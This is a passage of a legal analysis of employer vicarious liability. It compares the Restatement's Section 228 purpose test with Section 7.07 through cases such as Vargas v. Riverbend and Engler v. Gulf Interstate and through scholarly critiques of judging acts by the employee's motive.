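The drafters also dropped "too little actuated", the phrase McLeese objected to in *Trump v. Carroll*, because it contradicted "at least in part".

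An employer that can control how its employees work can reduce how often they commit torts. The drafters excluded purely personal wrongs partly because they doubted that this holds for deliberate misconduct distinct from assigned work, which they called "not a risk that an employer can effectively control". Such misconduct may also have no closer causal connection with the job than with the rest of the employee's life. For example, a delivery driver who attacks an old enemy on his rounds might as easily have met him on a day off.

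Employers can be liable even for what they could not have controlled. Geistfeld quotes the drafters' warning, also in comment b, that the range of an employer's effective control "is not the limit" of respondeat superior. A coal merchant is liable for a driver's momentary lapse of attention even if no amount of supervision would have prevented it.

### Escalation and departure

The drafters also distinguish between escalating work and departing from it, and only a departure is an independent course of conduct. An employee who does an assigned task too angrily or too roughly has escalated the work, and the employer remains liable. He departs from the work if he drops the task and starts something of his own. The same outburst could be either, depending on what the employee was doing at the time. Four illustrations to comment c, all quoted in Horton, show roughly where the drafters would draw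 the line.

In illustration 5, a junior manager at a fast-food restaurant is responsible for resolving customers' complaints. A customer who has waited too long complains to the cashier, who asks the manager for help. The customer swears loudly at the manager, who announces that he will listen no longer and slams his fist into a stack of plastic trays. One of the trays injures the customer. The restaurant's owner is liable because the outburst was incidental to handling the complaint.

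In Illustration 6, the customer also accuses the manager of misbehavior unrelated to his work at the restaurant. The owner is still liable. The manager may be angrier about the accusation than about the complaint, but he is still dealing with a customer who came to him with a complaint, and the drafters did not think the customer's change of subject should relieve the owner of liability.

In illustration 7, the manager follows the customer into the parking lot and assaults the customer there, saying that he cannot let the accusation go unanswered. This time the owner is not liable, because the manager has left his work to pursue someone for reasons of his own.

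Illustrations 6 and 7 differ in several ways at once. In illustration 7, the place is different, an assault replaces a blow to some trays, and the manager announces a personal motive. It's therefore unclear how section 7.07 would apply to a case in between, such as one in which the manager punches the customer across the counter while saying the same words. The unfinished complaint would suggest escalation, but the punch and the words would suggest departure. A court would have to decide which matters more, with little guidance from the illustrations.

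In Illustration 8, a truck driver is hauling cargo at night through an isolated area when a motorist behind him flashes the car's high beams. Enraged, the truck driver stops the truck so that it blocks the road and approaches the car, holding a length of pipe threateningly. He gives up when another driver begins to yell at him. The trucking company is not liable for the threat. The drafters place the departure at the point where he left the truck to threaten the motorist, which suggests they might have treated an injury from the sudden stop differently.

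The difference between the two jobs probably explains these results. A manager who handles complaints has to argue with angry people, and slamming the trays was a very bad way of doing that. The truck driver's job did not include getting out to argue with motorists. The severity of the harm can't explain the results, since the flying tray injures someone and the pipe does not. The origin of the quarrel can't explain them either, because the driver met the motorist, and the manager met the customer, only by doing their jobs.

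Real cases can be uglier than illustration 8. In *Kuehn v. White*, a Washington case that the First Circuit found very similar to Gonzalez's, a trucker hit a motorist on the head with a pipe as the motorist bent to pick up his glasses, and hit him again as he tried to get up. When the victim's wife asked whether he was trying to kill her husband, the trucker replied that nobody was going to give him the finger. Like the manager's remark in illustration 7, his reply was direct evidence of a personal motive, which most employees don't reveal so openly.

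### Vargas v. Riverbend

The Maine case involved a quarrel in which nobody used force. On August 16, 2020, Tiffany Vargas and Erika Acevedo stopped for an iced coffee at a McDonald's drive-through in Portland. Riverbend Management owned and operated the restaurant. Vargas is of African-American, Native American and Portuguese descent, and Acevedo is a Latina born in the Dominican Republic.

An employee named Andrew Mosley handed Vargas the coffee. When she asked for a cup of ice, he told her she would have to go through the drive-through again. She asked for his name, and he said "Bubba", closed the window and left. Another employee gave her the ice, told her not to mind Mosley because he was sometimes like that, and said his name was Andrew.

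After they drove away from the window, the women saw Mosley taking food to another car in the parking lot. As he walked back, Vargas called out something like "Have a nice day, Andrew." Mosley cursed at the women and used a racial slur. Vargas complained to McDonald's the next day, and Riverbend fired Mosley within a week.

The women sued under the Maine Human Rights Act, which forbids discrimination in restaurants and other places open to the public. Riverbend did not dispute that the slur violated the Act but denied that it was vicariously liable for Mosley. The trial judge, sitting without a jury, agreed with Riverbend. The Act makes an employer responsible for someone who acts in its interest but contains no test for when a person is doing so, so the courts turned to the Restatements. Riverbend relied on Section 228, and the women on Section 7.07.

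Maine's highest court chose Section 7.07 for this claim because the rule is more contemporary and more general, and because the Act has a remedial purpose. The court did not abandon the 1958 edition, which it thought might still be useful for negligence and other unintentional torts, so both versions of the purpose test remain available in Maine.

Horton drew two questions from Section 7.07(2). The first was whether the employee was performing assigned work or engaging in a course of conduct subject to the employer's control. The second was whether he was engaging in an independent course of conduct that he did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The answer to the first was clearly yes because Mosley was at work and under Riverbend's control when he used the slur, so Riverbend could win only on the second.

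The court found the incident a closer case than illustration 7. Vargas had not accused Mosley of anything or sworn at him. Mosley had not assaulted her or followed her into the parking lot, because he was already there. But the court reasoned that their dealings over the coffee had ended, and that a racial slur was as extreme a departure from Mosley's assigned work as an assault.

Whether the dealings had finished is debatable. Vargas used the name that Mosley had refused to give her, so her farewell was plainly about the dispute at the window. Mosley was also on his way back from serving another customer. One could say his reply escalated an argument with a customer, as in illustration 5. The court's stronger point was about what he said.

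In Horton, the court held that a court must consider the nature of the conduct as well as the employee's subjective intent. Comment c partly supports this, since the drafters wrote that the "character, extreme nature, or other circumstances" of an employee's actions may demonstrate a purely personal purpose. Under the comment, extremity is evidence of the employee's intent. The Horton court went further and reasoned that intent is not decisive if the conduct is so extreme and remote that it "could not reasonably have been intended to serve the employer".

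Kentucky's highest court had used similar language in *Papa John's International Inc. v. McCoy* (2008), a suit alleging malicious prosecution by a pizza driver. The court ruled for the driver's employer because the driver could not have intended the acts to serve any of the employer's purposes.

The word "reasonably" would matter if an employee sincerely but foolishly believed that his conduct was good for business. Suppose Mosley had believed that abusing difficult customers would keep them away and make the drive-through run faster. He would then have intended to serve Riverbend, and intent is the test under Section 7.07. Under Horton's version, a court could still rule for Riverbend. There was no sign that Mosley believed this. He was not one of the five trial witnesses, so the judge had to infer his purpose from other people's accounts and from the slur itself.

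The Maine Employment Lawyers Association, which was not a party, asked the court to adopt a stricter rule borrowed from cases in which supervisors harass their subordinates. The court declined because it saw nothing in a restaurant worker's dealings with a customer comparable to the power that employers give supervisors over subordinates.

### A policy as evidence of purpose

Horton reasoned that a court cannot tell whether conduct is independent of an employer's interests without knowing those interests. An employee who discriminates against a customer is more likely to be serving the employer's interests if the employer practices or tolerates discrimination. The employer's policies, training and discipline are therefore relevant. Any reason the employer had to foresee such conduct from this employee is also relevant, although the text of Section 7.07 does not mention foreseeability.

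Riverbend had a zero-tolerance policy on discrimination and trained its employees in it. There was no evidence that it had ever tolerated discrimination, and it had received no earlier complaint that Mosley discriminated. It acted on Vargas's complaint immediately and apologized to her. The court also noted that the women had gone back to the restaurant after Mosley's dismissal without an unpleasant experience.

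If Mosley had been through the training, he had reason to know that Riverbend did not want its customers abused, which makes it less likely that he thought he was helping Riverbend. His dismissal and the apology came afterward, so they cannot show what he intended, though they are some evidence that the company meant what it said in its policy. The women's later visits show very little about his intent or the company's sincerity.

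There is also a tension with comment c, because an anti-discrimination policy is an instruction, and disregarding an instruction does not take an employee outside the scope of employment. If a policy alone could end liability, a corporation could forbid every wrong and then disown whatever its employees do, as Harris warned. Horton's opinion guards against this to some extent by treating the policy only as evidence and recognizing that an employer's failure to enforce it vigorously and consistently may support liability.

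One way to reconcile the two is to ask whether the forbidden act could have advanced the work. A ban on speeding is poor evidence that a speeding driver had stopped working for the merchant, because speeding can get the coal there sooner. It is hard to see how a racial slur could advance a restaurant's work, so Riverbend's policy mostly confirmed an inference the court could have drawn without it.

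The approach is less convincing where discrimination might be profitable. A rental agent might turn away Black applicants because she believes the other tenants will pay more if she does, even though her employer forbids this and has disciplined people for it. She would be breaking the rule to make the employer money, which is a purpose of the employer in any ordinary sense. Yet Horton wrote that a clear and vigorously enforced policy "tends to refute" the contention that an employee could reasonably have meant to serve the employer by discriminating. A court that gave the policy much weight here would excuse the employer for a wrong its employee committed on its behalf, and the text of Section 7.07 offers no good basis for that.

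### Engler v. Gulf Interstate

When Arizona's highest court adopted Section 7.07, it rejected the argument that an employee on a long business trip is working the whole time. One could make that argument if fixed hours and places no longer set the limits of employment.

The facts come from Berch (2012), in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc*. Ian Gray lived in Houston and was working for Gulf, an energy consulting company, on a natural gas compressor in Los Algodones, Mexico. Each week he flew to San Diego, rented a car and drove to Yuma, Arizona. He stayed in a hotel there and crossed the border to the site every day. Gulf reimbursed him for the hotel, the car and his meals. It also paid him for the daily journey, because the border crossing was often slow, and counted his working day from when he left the hotel until he returned.

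On December 11, 2007, Gray got back to the hotel at about 7:30 p.m. and soon went out to a restaurant with a co-worker. On the way back, he made an improper left turn and hit a motorcycle, seriously injuring its driver, Aaron Engler.

The trial court ruled for Gulf without a trial. Thirteen days later, the Arizona Court of Appeals published *McCloud v. Kimbro*, which held that an employee on out-of-town travel is within the scope of employment while driving to and from a restaurant for a regular meal. When Engler appealed, the same court reached the opposite conclusion about Gray. The Arizona Supreme Court took the case to resolve the conflict and ruled for Gulf.

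Berch reasoned that Gray was free to do as he wished once he returned to the hotel. Gulf did not control where, when or even whether he ate dinner, and a meal with a colleague was still a social occasion. Engler argued that Gray's whole stay in Yuma was for Gulf's benefit and that Gray had to eat. Berch agreed that Gray had to eat, but did not accept that this turned his personal time into work time. *McCloud* involved a state regulation that expressly covered officers driving to meals, and the court rejected any broader rule the case implied.

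Engler also asked the court to apply principles of workers' compensation, the no-fault system for employees injured at work. Courts interpret workers' compensation laws generously in the employee's favor. Berch refused because workers' compensation protects a limited group, injured employees, whereas respondeat superior exposes an employer to claims from an indefinite number of other people.

*Cox v. Enloe* (1937), an Arizona decision that Potts discusses, gave more support to the argument about dinner. A truck driver left his normal route to go home for a jacket and then caused a collision. The court thought a jury might find that the coat and his dinner were as necessary to a successful night trip to Phoenix as the truck's oil and gasoline. The two decisions are compatible, since the driver in *Cox* still had a trip to complete and Gray had finished work for the day. But that distinction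 depends on working hours, which the drafters of Section 7.07 had tried to make less important. Gulf probably benefited from having already defined when Gray's workday ended.

Berch's wording of the test may cause trouble in a later case. It places an employee's independent course of action outside the scope of employment only if the action does not serve the employer and the employer neither controls it nor has a right to control it. Gray's drive met both conditions. Mosley's slur would meet only the first, because he was under Riverbend's control at the time. Read literally, the Arizona test would keep the slur within the scope of employment, while Maine's court, applying the same section of the Restatement, put it outside.

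Potts welcomed the emphasis on control and described control as now the sole test for vicarious liability in Arizona. On this reading, serving the employer's business is only a sign of control, though an exception can still cover a wholly independent act. Potts gives the example of a gun dealer's employee who tests guns for fun behind the shop, against company policy, and accidentally shoots a neighbor. Potts thinks the employer might now be liable because it could control the employee's conduct at work. If the employee deliberately shot a customer, the exception would apply and the employer would not be liable.

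Section 7.07 gives only weak support for treating the accident as within the scope of employment. The employee fired the guns against orders and for his own amusement, which looks like an independent course of conduct. The neighbor's lawyer would do better to argue that testing guns is part of the job in a gun shop, so the employee was doing assigned work recklessly.

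## Where the two rules agree and where they differ

Under Section 228, the shop would owe the neighbor nothing for the gun-shop accident, because the employee fired the guns for his own amusement and had no purpose to serve the shop. The neighbor's lawyer would have a better argument under Section 7.07 because, under its wording, an act that is part of the job does not need a purpose to serve the employer.

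### The two rules as logic

In outline, an act is within the scope of employment under each rule if the following is true:

- Section 228: the act is the right kind of work, and it happens at roughly the authorized time and place, and the employee has some purpose to serve the employer, and any intentional force is force the employer could expect.
- Section 7.07: the act is assigned work or is under the employer's control, and it is not both part of an independent course of conduct and without any purpose to serve the employer.

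Under the second half of the newer rule, Section 7.07, an act is not excluded if it is still part of the job or if the employee means it to serve the employer in some way. Purpose therefore matters under Section 7.07 only when the act is no longer part of the job, whereas Section 228 requires a purpose to serve the employer for every act. Comment b to Section 7.07 blurs this difference, but the section's text is fairly clear.

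Section 228 applies "if, but only if" its requirements are met, so its list is complete. Section 7.07 uses a plain "when" in both sentences, so some acts fit neither sentence and others fit both. The cashier who tackles a thief on her holiday fits neither, because she is not working or under the store's control but does mean to serve it. Mosley, the McDonald's worker who shouted a slur, fits the first sentence because he was under his employer's control, and also the second because he was pursuing a purpose of his own.

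The outline above follows *Vargas v. Riverbend Management LLC* (2024), in which the Maine Supreme Judicial Court read the first sentence as a requirement and the exclusion as overriding it. Arizona's wording would resolve the overlap the other way.

The rules also have different defaults. Under Section 228, the employer wins if evidence is lacking on any one requirement. Under Section 7.07, once the plaintiff shows assigned work or control, the act is within the scope of employment unless the exclusion applies. The text does not specify who has to prove the exclusion.

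This difference matters most when nobody knows what the employee was trying to do. Suppose a courier is several miles off his route when he dies in a crash that also injures a motorist, and nobody can find out why he was there. He was driving the company's van during working hours, and a dispatcher could redirect him by radio at any time. Under Section 228, the motorist has to prove that the courier meant to serve the company. Comment a to Section 235 allows an inference of purpose from an authorized act at an authorized time and place, but the unexplained detour weakens it. Under Section 7.07, the motorist can point to the dispatcher's control and argue that there is no evidence of an independent course of conduct. This puts the motorist in a better position, but most of the advantage would disappear if the judge expected the motorist to disprove an independent course of conduct.

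*Vargas* is a reason not to overstate the importance of the default. Mosley was plainly under Riverbend's control, yet the court treated the lack of evidence that Riverbend had ever tolerated discrimination as favoring Riverbend. The court did so partly because Riverbend had won at trial, and an appeals court may infer facts that support the trial judge's decision.

The American Law Institute has since drafted a third version of the rule, for its Restatement of Torts. McLoud (2026) quotes the 2023 draft of the new Section 5 in *An Extension of the Law of Torts or Not?*. Under the draft, the employee must be doing assigned work or something under the employer's control, and must also intend the conduct "in any way to serve any purpose of the employer". The first condition comes almost word for word from Section 7.07. The second turns that section's exclusion back into a requirement, though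 a very easy one to meet. The gun-shop employee's neighbor would probably lose under this draft, as under Section 228.

The American Law Institute's members ran out of time to discuss that section in 2023. According to the Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, in 2025 they approved a later draft containing a Section 5 on scope of employment, and lawyers may cite that draft as the Institute's position until the official text appears.

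### Six cases under both rules

The table gives the likely results for six invented cases. In each, the employee has committed a tort, and "within" means the employer is liable for it.

| What the employee does | Section 228 | Section 7.07 |
|---|---|---|
| A sales director at home writes to a client at 11 p.m. and falsely accuses a competitor of fraud | Probably within; uncertain if the firm has fixed hours | Within |
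| A bouncer throws out a drunk customer almost entirely because the man owes him money | Within in most states; in the District of Columbia a jury could decide otherwise | Within |
| A store clerk arguing with a customer about a refund loses his temper and punches him across the counter | Outside if he acted only from anger; a jury question in the District | Uncertain |
| A mild-mannered clerk collecting an overdue bill breaks the customer's finger to make him pay | Outside | Probably within |
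| A tanker driver lights a cigarette while unloading gasoline and starts a fire | Probably within | Within, unless smoking counts as a separate course of conduct |
| A waiter finishes his shift, follows a customer to a bus stop and hits him over a private insult | Outside | Outside |

The waiter's case is easy because he has stopped working, the restaurant does not control what he does at the bus stop, and he is not trying to help it. The restaurant would not be liable even under the District's rule. Under that rule, a purpose to serve the employer in the moments before the blow can be enough, but the waiter had stopped serving the restaurant before he set off.

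The sales director's message is the kind of case the 2006 drafters had in mind. Writing to clients is her job, so Section 7.07 covers it at any hour. Section 228 probably does too, because its limits on time and place are flexible. Under the comments to Section 233, when employment starts and stops depends on its terms and all the facts. A firm that expects its staff to answer clients at night has in effect authorized those hours. The two rules could give different results if the firm had forbidden work after six o'clock. The firm could then argue under Section 228 that she was far outside her authorized time, but under Section 7.07 she would only have disregarded an instruction, which would not by itself put the message outside the scope of her employment.

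The two rules differ on the bouncer because of the words "too little actuated". Throwing out drunk customers is his job, the bar expects him to use some force, and he acts partly to serve the bar, though mostly for personal reasons. His slight purpose to serve the bar is enough to avoid the exclusion in Section 7.07. It also satisfies Section 228(1), and most courts would stop there, but a jury in the District could find the purpose insignificant and the bar not liable.

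The clerk's punch is harder to decide. If the clerk acted only from anger, the store wins under Section 228 for the same reason as the trucking company in *Nichols*. A jury in the District could still find the store liable, because the clerk was defending its refund policy moments earlier. The official illustrations to Section 7.07 leave this kind of case open. The punch seems a little more likely to count as an escalation than as a departure, but a court that followed *Vargas* could find it extreme enough to be a departure.

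The two rules differ most in the case of the broken finger. The clerk was collecting a bill on his employer's instructions, and he hurt the customer to get the employer's money. But Section 228(1)(d) also requires that the employer could expect the intentional force, and nobody expected this from him. The store is therefore not liable, even though the clerk acted entirely on its behalf. Section 7.07 has no separate condition about force. The clerk's purpose rules out the exclusion, so the store's best argument is that breaking fingers is not a way of performing assigned work. The store could also borrow Maine's suggestion that conduct may be too extreme for an employee to have reasonably meant it to serve the employer. Neither argument has much support in the text of Section 7.07.

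The result for the tanker driver depends on how one describes his conduct. If the relevant conduct is smoking, he had no purpose to serve his employer, because he smoked for his own pleasure. If it is unloading gasoline while holding a lit cigarette, he plainly had such a purpose. The second description is more natural because the delivery made the cigarette dangerous. Section 7.07 reaches that result more directly, since comment c treats carelessness in assigned work as part of the work. Section 228 leaves more room for argument, and the D.C. judges expressly left open whether their rule about the timing of an employee's purpose applies to negligence.

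The two rules diverge if the facts change slightly. Suppose the driver finishes unloading, walks to a designated smoking area for a break, and throws his match toward a drain full of fumes. He is no longer delivering anything, so it is hard to find that he meant to serve the employer, as Section 228 requires. Under Section 7.07, the injured person could argue that the employer controlled the break through its rules about where and when to smoke. The employer would reply that a cigarette break is an independent course of conduct, and a court could accept either argument.

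### The claim that the rules mirror each other

In *Hedgeye Risk Management v. Heldman* (2019), a federal trial court in Washington wrote in a footnote that the principles of the 2006 Restatement "largely mirror" those of the 1958 one. In *Vargas*, the Maine Supreme Judicial Court quoted this and agreed with it "as a general matter." The trial judge in that case had also thought the result would be the same under either version. But the Maine court identified two differences. Section 7.07 gives less weight to working hours and the workplace, and its test of assigned work or control is somewhat more concrete than the 1958 test of whether an act was of the same general nature as authorized work.

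Both rules make employers liable for unauthorized acts, including some deliberate wrongs. Both can cover acts done partly for the employee's own reasons, and both excuse the employer when an employee leaves work to pursue a personal grudge. On mixed motives, the 2006 text may describe the courts' practice under Section 228 better than Section 228 does. The 2006 text says that "most cases apply the standard stated" in the new rule. McLeese, dissenting in part in *Trump v. Carroll*, thought this was an understatement.

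Control is also less new than it looks. The Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *Spencer v. V.I.P., Inc.* (2006) concerned Justin Laliberte, an hourly warehouse employee who volunteered to help set up a car show his employer sponsored at a speedway. Volunteers received $25 and a T-shirt. Laliberte started at six in the morning and finished in about an hour. On the drive home he crossed into the oncoming lane, killing Nancy Spencer and injuring James and Brittany Spencer. The trial court ruled for the employer without a trial.

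Three of the five appeals judges disagreed, applying Section 228. They thought the $25 might partly be payment for the journey, that Laliberte travelled when his employer would have expected, and that he could not have done the work without making the journey. Chief Justice Saufley dissented because the employer had no control over Laliberte's car, his route, his speed or whether he went home at all. Laliberte was on his way to collect his daughter for an outing.

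Saufley found the control requirement in the 1958 commentary. Under comment c to Section 228, an employer is not liable for work that it has no right to control. An illustration to Section 233 describes a butcher's assistant who agrees to drop off the shop's knives for grinding on his way home. He has a purpose to serve the shop, but he is not acting as its employee on the trip unless the shop has given him a vehicle that remains under its control.

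The 2006 drafters therefore moved an old condition from the comments into the rule. That can change results, because courts often quote a rule and ignore its comments. The majority in *Spencer* went through the requirements of Section 228(1) and never discussed control. Under Section 7.07, it would have had to decide whether the drive home was assigned work or under the employer's control. The employer would then have had a much better chance, as Gulf did in *Engler*, where its employee was driving back from dinner. So the newer rule is not always worse for employers, even though it drops the limits on time, place and unexpected force.

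*Trump v. Carroll* is the main evidence that the two rules differ, because the D.C. court declined to follow the newer one on two points. It knowingly kept the phrase "too little actuated," which the 2006 drafters had dropped, and it rejected what it took to be Section 7.07's broader view of timing.

The disagreement about "too little actuated" has probably had little practical effect so far. McLeese pointed out that no jury in the District appears to have ever had to decide whether a real purpose to serve an employer was too small.

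The difference in timing matters more, but Blackburne-Rigsby may have overstated it. The Maine Supreme Judicial Court read the 2006 illustration about the enraged truck driver as showing that an employee's conduct "can change in a moment" from within the scope of employment to outside it. On that reading, a course of conduct can be as short as climbing down from a cab. The District's rule, under which courts look at the moments before the wrong, could be harder on employers than Maine's version of Section 7.07. A District jury might find that a driver who had been delivering cargo seconds before he picked up a pipe still had the necessary purpose, while the 2006 illustration puts him outside the scope of employment.

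The claim in *Hedgeye* is a reasonable guide when the employee's purpose is clear and nobody used unexpected force, but it applies poorly to the case of the clerk who broke a finger. Courts applying the same rule also disagree enough about timing that the choice of state may matter more than the choice of Restatement.

### Which states follow which rule

There seems to be no reliable count of the states that follow each version. Geistfeld writes that the motive test "rules the land" and that most courts have rejected California's alternative, which depends on whether the wrong was a foreseeable risk of the business. But that majority includes courts that use either Restatement and courts that use neither one's exact wording.

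Counting the jurisdictions that follow each rule is difficult because courts often cite a Restatement without clearly adopting it. The District of Columbia's highest court cited Section 228 with approval in 1978 and quoted it in 1981 without treating it as a strict test. It adopted the definition in 1987 and kept quoting it for various purposes, but did not confirm until 2023 that it had formally adopted the language of both subsections. A survey in 1985 could easily have classified the District differently from one in 1990.

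The District follows Section 228 but reads it more broadly. Arizona follows Section 7.07, which its highest court called the appropriate test in *Engler v. Gulf Interstate*. Maine's highest court has used both sections. In 2006 it applied Section 228 in *Spencer*, noting that the new Restatement now existed but that the old one had been in force at the time of the accident. It turned to Section 7.07 in *Vargas* but did not abandon the older edition.

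Other states have moved away from both texts, at least for some wrongs. Steenson (2026), in *Vicarious Liability in Sexual Misconduct Cases in Minnesota*, calls Minnesota's approach unique in American law because it uses one standard for negligence and another for intentional wrongs. Under the second, an employer can be liable if the tort was a well-known hazard of the employment. Alaska's highest court has treated Section 228 as relevant since 1973 but has read its purpose requirement much more broadly. Louisiana's courts, according to McLoud, often use a four-factor test from a 1974 case instead of requiring a purpose to serve.

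A state's choice of text also doesn't reliably predict how its courts will rule. Delaware's highest court kept the words "in part to serve" in *Doe v. State* (2013), but McLoud reports that it read them broadly enough to cover an on-duty police officer's alleged sexual assault of a shoplifting suspect he was driving to court. Most courts that apply the same words would have ruled the other way.

No state high court appears to have chosen between the two versions in 2025 or 2026. The Texas Supreme Court decided a related case, *Seward v. Santander*, in May 2025. A suspect detained by an off-duty police officer working as a Home Depot security guard shot two people, and the plaintiffs alleged that the officer's careless handling of the suspect led to the shooting. The court did not decide whether a private employer can be vicariously liable for an officer's police work, because the plaintiffs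 had not raised the question. In a concurrence, Justice Busby discussed a Tennessee decision that relied on Section 226 of the 1958 Restatement, under which one act can serve two employers at once. He also noted that Texas treats the right to control as the "supreme test" of an employer's vicarious liability, but he did not compare Section 228 with Section 7.07.

In March 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on vicarious liability in cases about teachers who allegedly abused students. NJSBA's *New Jersey Supreme Court Issues a Decision Concerning Vicarious Liability* (2026) explains that the court created a test for abuse outside the scope of employment, so it did not need to choose a definition of that scope.

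Justice Sotomayor's citation of Section 228 in *United States Postal Service v. Konan* does not settle which rule applies at the federal level, because it came in a dissent and state law usually supplies the test for federal employees. ALI's notice about the dissent shows how easily the two versions are confused. It lists the requirements about kind of work, time and place, and purpose, but omits the one about force. It also describes the excluded conduct as "motivated solely by personal reasons" instead of "too little actuated", which brings it much closer to the 2006 rule.

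## Objections to judging an act by the employee's motive

Under the purpose test in either Restatement, an employer is usually not liable when an employee hurts someone for wholly personal reasons. In *Vicarious Liability in Torts*, Chamallas (2013) found little academic support for the test, and Geistfeld dates criticism of it back more than a century. Most judges have kept the test anyway.

### Power that comes with the job

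Burton, a Utah woman, went to a clinic called Alta Pain Physicians for chronic pain treatment. She alleged that Oscar Johnson, a physician assistant there, touched her sexually without permission and threatened to withhold her medication unless she performed sexual acts with him. She settled with Johnson but kept up her claims against the clinic and Michael Chen, the doctor who supervised him. A lower court ruled for the clinic and Chen without a trial, and the Utah Supreme Court upheld that ruling in *Burton v. Chen* (2023).

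Johnson could make that threat only because the clinic had given him control over Burton's access to her medication. Geistfeld argues that this ought to matter in deciding whether the clinic should pay, and objects that it is irrelevant under the purpose test.

*Burton* is weaker evidence against the purpose requirement itself, though, than it appears. The trial judge had relied on Johnson's motive, but the Supreme Court held that sexual abuse was not the general kind of work the clinic employed Johnson to do, and saw no need to discuss why he did it. Burton would therefore still have lost if Utah had dropped only the purpose requirement. Geistfeld can still use the case because he calls the whole group of requirements, including the one about kind of work, the "motive test."

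Burton needed a rule based on the risks of the job, and she asked the court to adopt one, arguing that sexual misconduct is a foreseeable consequence of treating patients in pain clinics. The court replied that anyone who wants to overturn a precedent has a heavy burden and must address both its reasoning and how firmly it has become established. Burton had done little more than assert that the old rule was unfair, so the court's refusal was partly a criticism of her argument and only a weak endorsement of the rule.

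Purpose does decide other cases of this type. In a 2004 Texas case, a neurologist testing the strength of a patient's hands told her to put them behind her back and squeeze an object. He first gave her a metal weight, then put her hand on his penis. The court ruled for his employer because it considered the examination a pretense for his own gratification.

Chamallas compares the Texas case with *Brown v. Argenbright Security*, a District of Columbia case. A guard searched a twelve-year-old girl he suspected of stealing candy from a Safeway store, and the search allegedly turned into an assault. The court allowed the claim against the guard's employer to proceed because a search for stolen goods serves the employer, at least in part. Chamallas finds it hard to see why an examination to detect disease is any different, since detecting disease is a medical employer's business. The best answer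 is that the guard may have begun with a real search, whereas the Texas court thought the neurologist was only pretending to conduct an examination. But the neurologist did begin with the weight, and in both cases the task gave the employee access to the victim's body.

Chamallas argues more broadly that courts treat sexual wrongs as exceptional. In 2005 Oklahoma's highest court considered the case of a daycare worker who could not get a baby to stop crying and struck its head against a shelf twice, fracturing its skull. Although she received a ten-year sentence, the court let a jury decide whether her employer was liable, because she had reacted emotionally to something she was doing for the employer. Chamallas asks why anger at a crying baby counts as part of the job if sexual desire for a patient is always private. She attributes the difference partly to people's tendency to blame bad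 acts on the offender's character and to look for a single cause. As a result, a court that has identified lust as the motive may not ask how the workplace contributed.

Her evidence suggests that the purpose test is only part of the problem. California's courts had moved away from it in 1946, yet the state's Supreme Court refused in 1989 to hold a school district liable for a teacher who molested a pupil during an official program, and in 1995 to hold a hospital liable for a technician who molested a pregnant patient while pretending it was part of her ultrasound. In 1991 it did allow an employer to be held liable for a police officer who raped a motorist he had stopped. A lower court later declined to extend that ruling to a private security guard who did the same thing, although he too had a uniform, a marked car and a gun.

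Chamallas proposes a more specific change than abolishing the purpose test. She would hold an employer liable for sexual abuse if it materially increased the risk by giving employees power over vulnerable people or regular intimate contact with clients. The clinic in *Burton* would probably be liable under that rule.

The drafters of the new Restatement of Torts have tried a similar exception. According to McLoud, their main rule keeps the purpose requirement, but in August 2024 they circulated a preliminary draft of a separate Section 5A on sexual assault. An assault could fall within the scope of employment without any purpose to serve the employer if it met four conditions:

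- The job creates a foreseeable risk of sexual assault.
- The employer enables the assault by giving the employee power or influence over the victim, or a chance to win the victim's trust.
- The victim is particularly vulnerable, for example because of age, detention or medical need.
- The assault happens during assigned work or conduct under the employer's control.

The drafters conceded that no American jurisdiction had yet gone this far. The section appeared in a preliminary draft, which is the earliest stage of the Institute's process. If the Institute adopted it, the law would still treat sexual assault as an exception, but in the victim's favor.

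One defense of the purpose test is that clinics, schools and volunteer groups cannot raise their prices to cover claims over employees' misconduct as a business can, and that the public loses essential services if they close. *Bad Samaritans Make Dangerous Precedent* (1991) makes this argument in criticizing *Doe v. Samaritan Counseling Center*, a 1990 Alaska decision about a therapist who allegedly fondled a client during counseling sessions and later had a sexual relationship with her. Alaska's highest court let the client sue the counseling center. It treated the purpose requirement as met if the wrong arose out of the therapist's legitimate work and was reasonably incidental to it.

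The concern that liability could bankrupt schools and other charities is serious, but it has little to do with motive. A careless bus driver can also bankrupt a school, and the school is liable for that under the purpose test. A cap on damages would protect charities more directly.

### What counts as serving the employer

Geistfeld also doubts that anyone can say what serving an employer means. He cites laboratory research in which people were about 10 to 12 percent more productive if experimenters had improved their mood. If happier workers produce more, almost anything an employee enjoys could count as serving the employer. For example, the gun-shop employee who fires the shop's guns for fun may return to work in a better mood and so be more productive.

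Courts have faced this problem when employees go out for lunch. In *Christensen v. Swenson* (1994), a security guard at a Utah steel plant drove to a nearby café during a short break and was in a crash. Utah's Supreme Court concluded that a jury could find she was acting partly for her employer. Two of the employer's managers had admitted that breaks benefit both the company and the employee, and the guard said that going to that café let her spend more time at her post.

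In 2022, the Texas Supreme Court decided a case about an oilfield worker who crashed on his way to a remote site after buying the food and water he needed for twelve-hour shifts in the heat. A lower court thought the supplies helped the employer by keeping him fit to work. The Supreme Court reversed, observing that nearly everything a worker does to meet personal needs indirectly benefits the employer.

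A good reply to the example of the happy worker is that the test depends on what the employee was trying to do, and an act can benefit the employer without that being its purpose. Someone who eats because she is hungry is not trying to raise output, even if lunch has that effect. Similarly, the gun-shop employee was not trying to improve his sales that afternoon.

The reply works less well for the guard, who gave a work-related reason for choosing the café. Most people could give such a reason for most of what they do during a working day, and even a minor one may be enough to satisfy the words "at least in part". The phrase "too little actuated", which McLeese wanted to discard in *Trump v. Carroll*, would be useful here, because a jury could accept that the guard cared about getting back to her post and still find that she drove to the café mainly to eat.

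The problem also arises with violence. In a 1936 case, a drunken boatswain struck a sleeping sailor, told him to get up and start work, and went on fighting. Judge Learned Hand thought the boatswain might have believed he was acting for the ship. In 2011 a Georgia court considered a messenger who kicked a security guard in the head while she was clamping a wheel of his illegally parked truck. He testified that his employer had put him under "enormous time pressure" and that he wanted to finish his deliveries. The court left the question to a jury. There was no comparable evidence about Gonzalez, the trucker who stabbed a motorist in Maine, and his employer won. Brief testimony about being in a hurry can therefore make a large difference to whether the employer pays.

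Comment b to Section 7.07 of the 2006 Restatement admits that an employee's intention can be difficult to apply as a test, but rejects foreseeability as worse. According to the comment, using foreseeability here would cause confusion because the term already has a settled meaning in negligence law, and the results would be less predictable. The California cases partly support the prediction, since few people could have guessed that a police officer's employer would be liable and a uniformed guard's would not. But Chamallas found the results under the purpose test just as erratic, and her comparison of the neurologist with the store guard supports her, so neither test is much more predictable than the other.

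### Control and unauthorized acts

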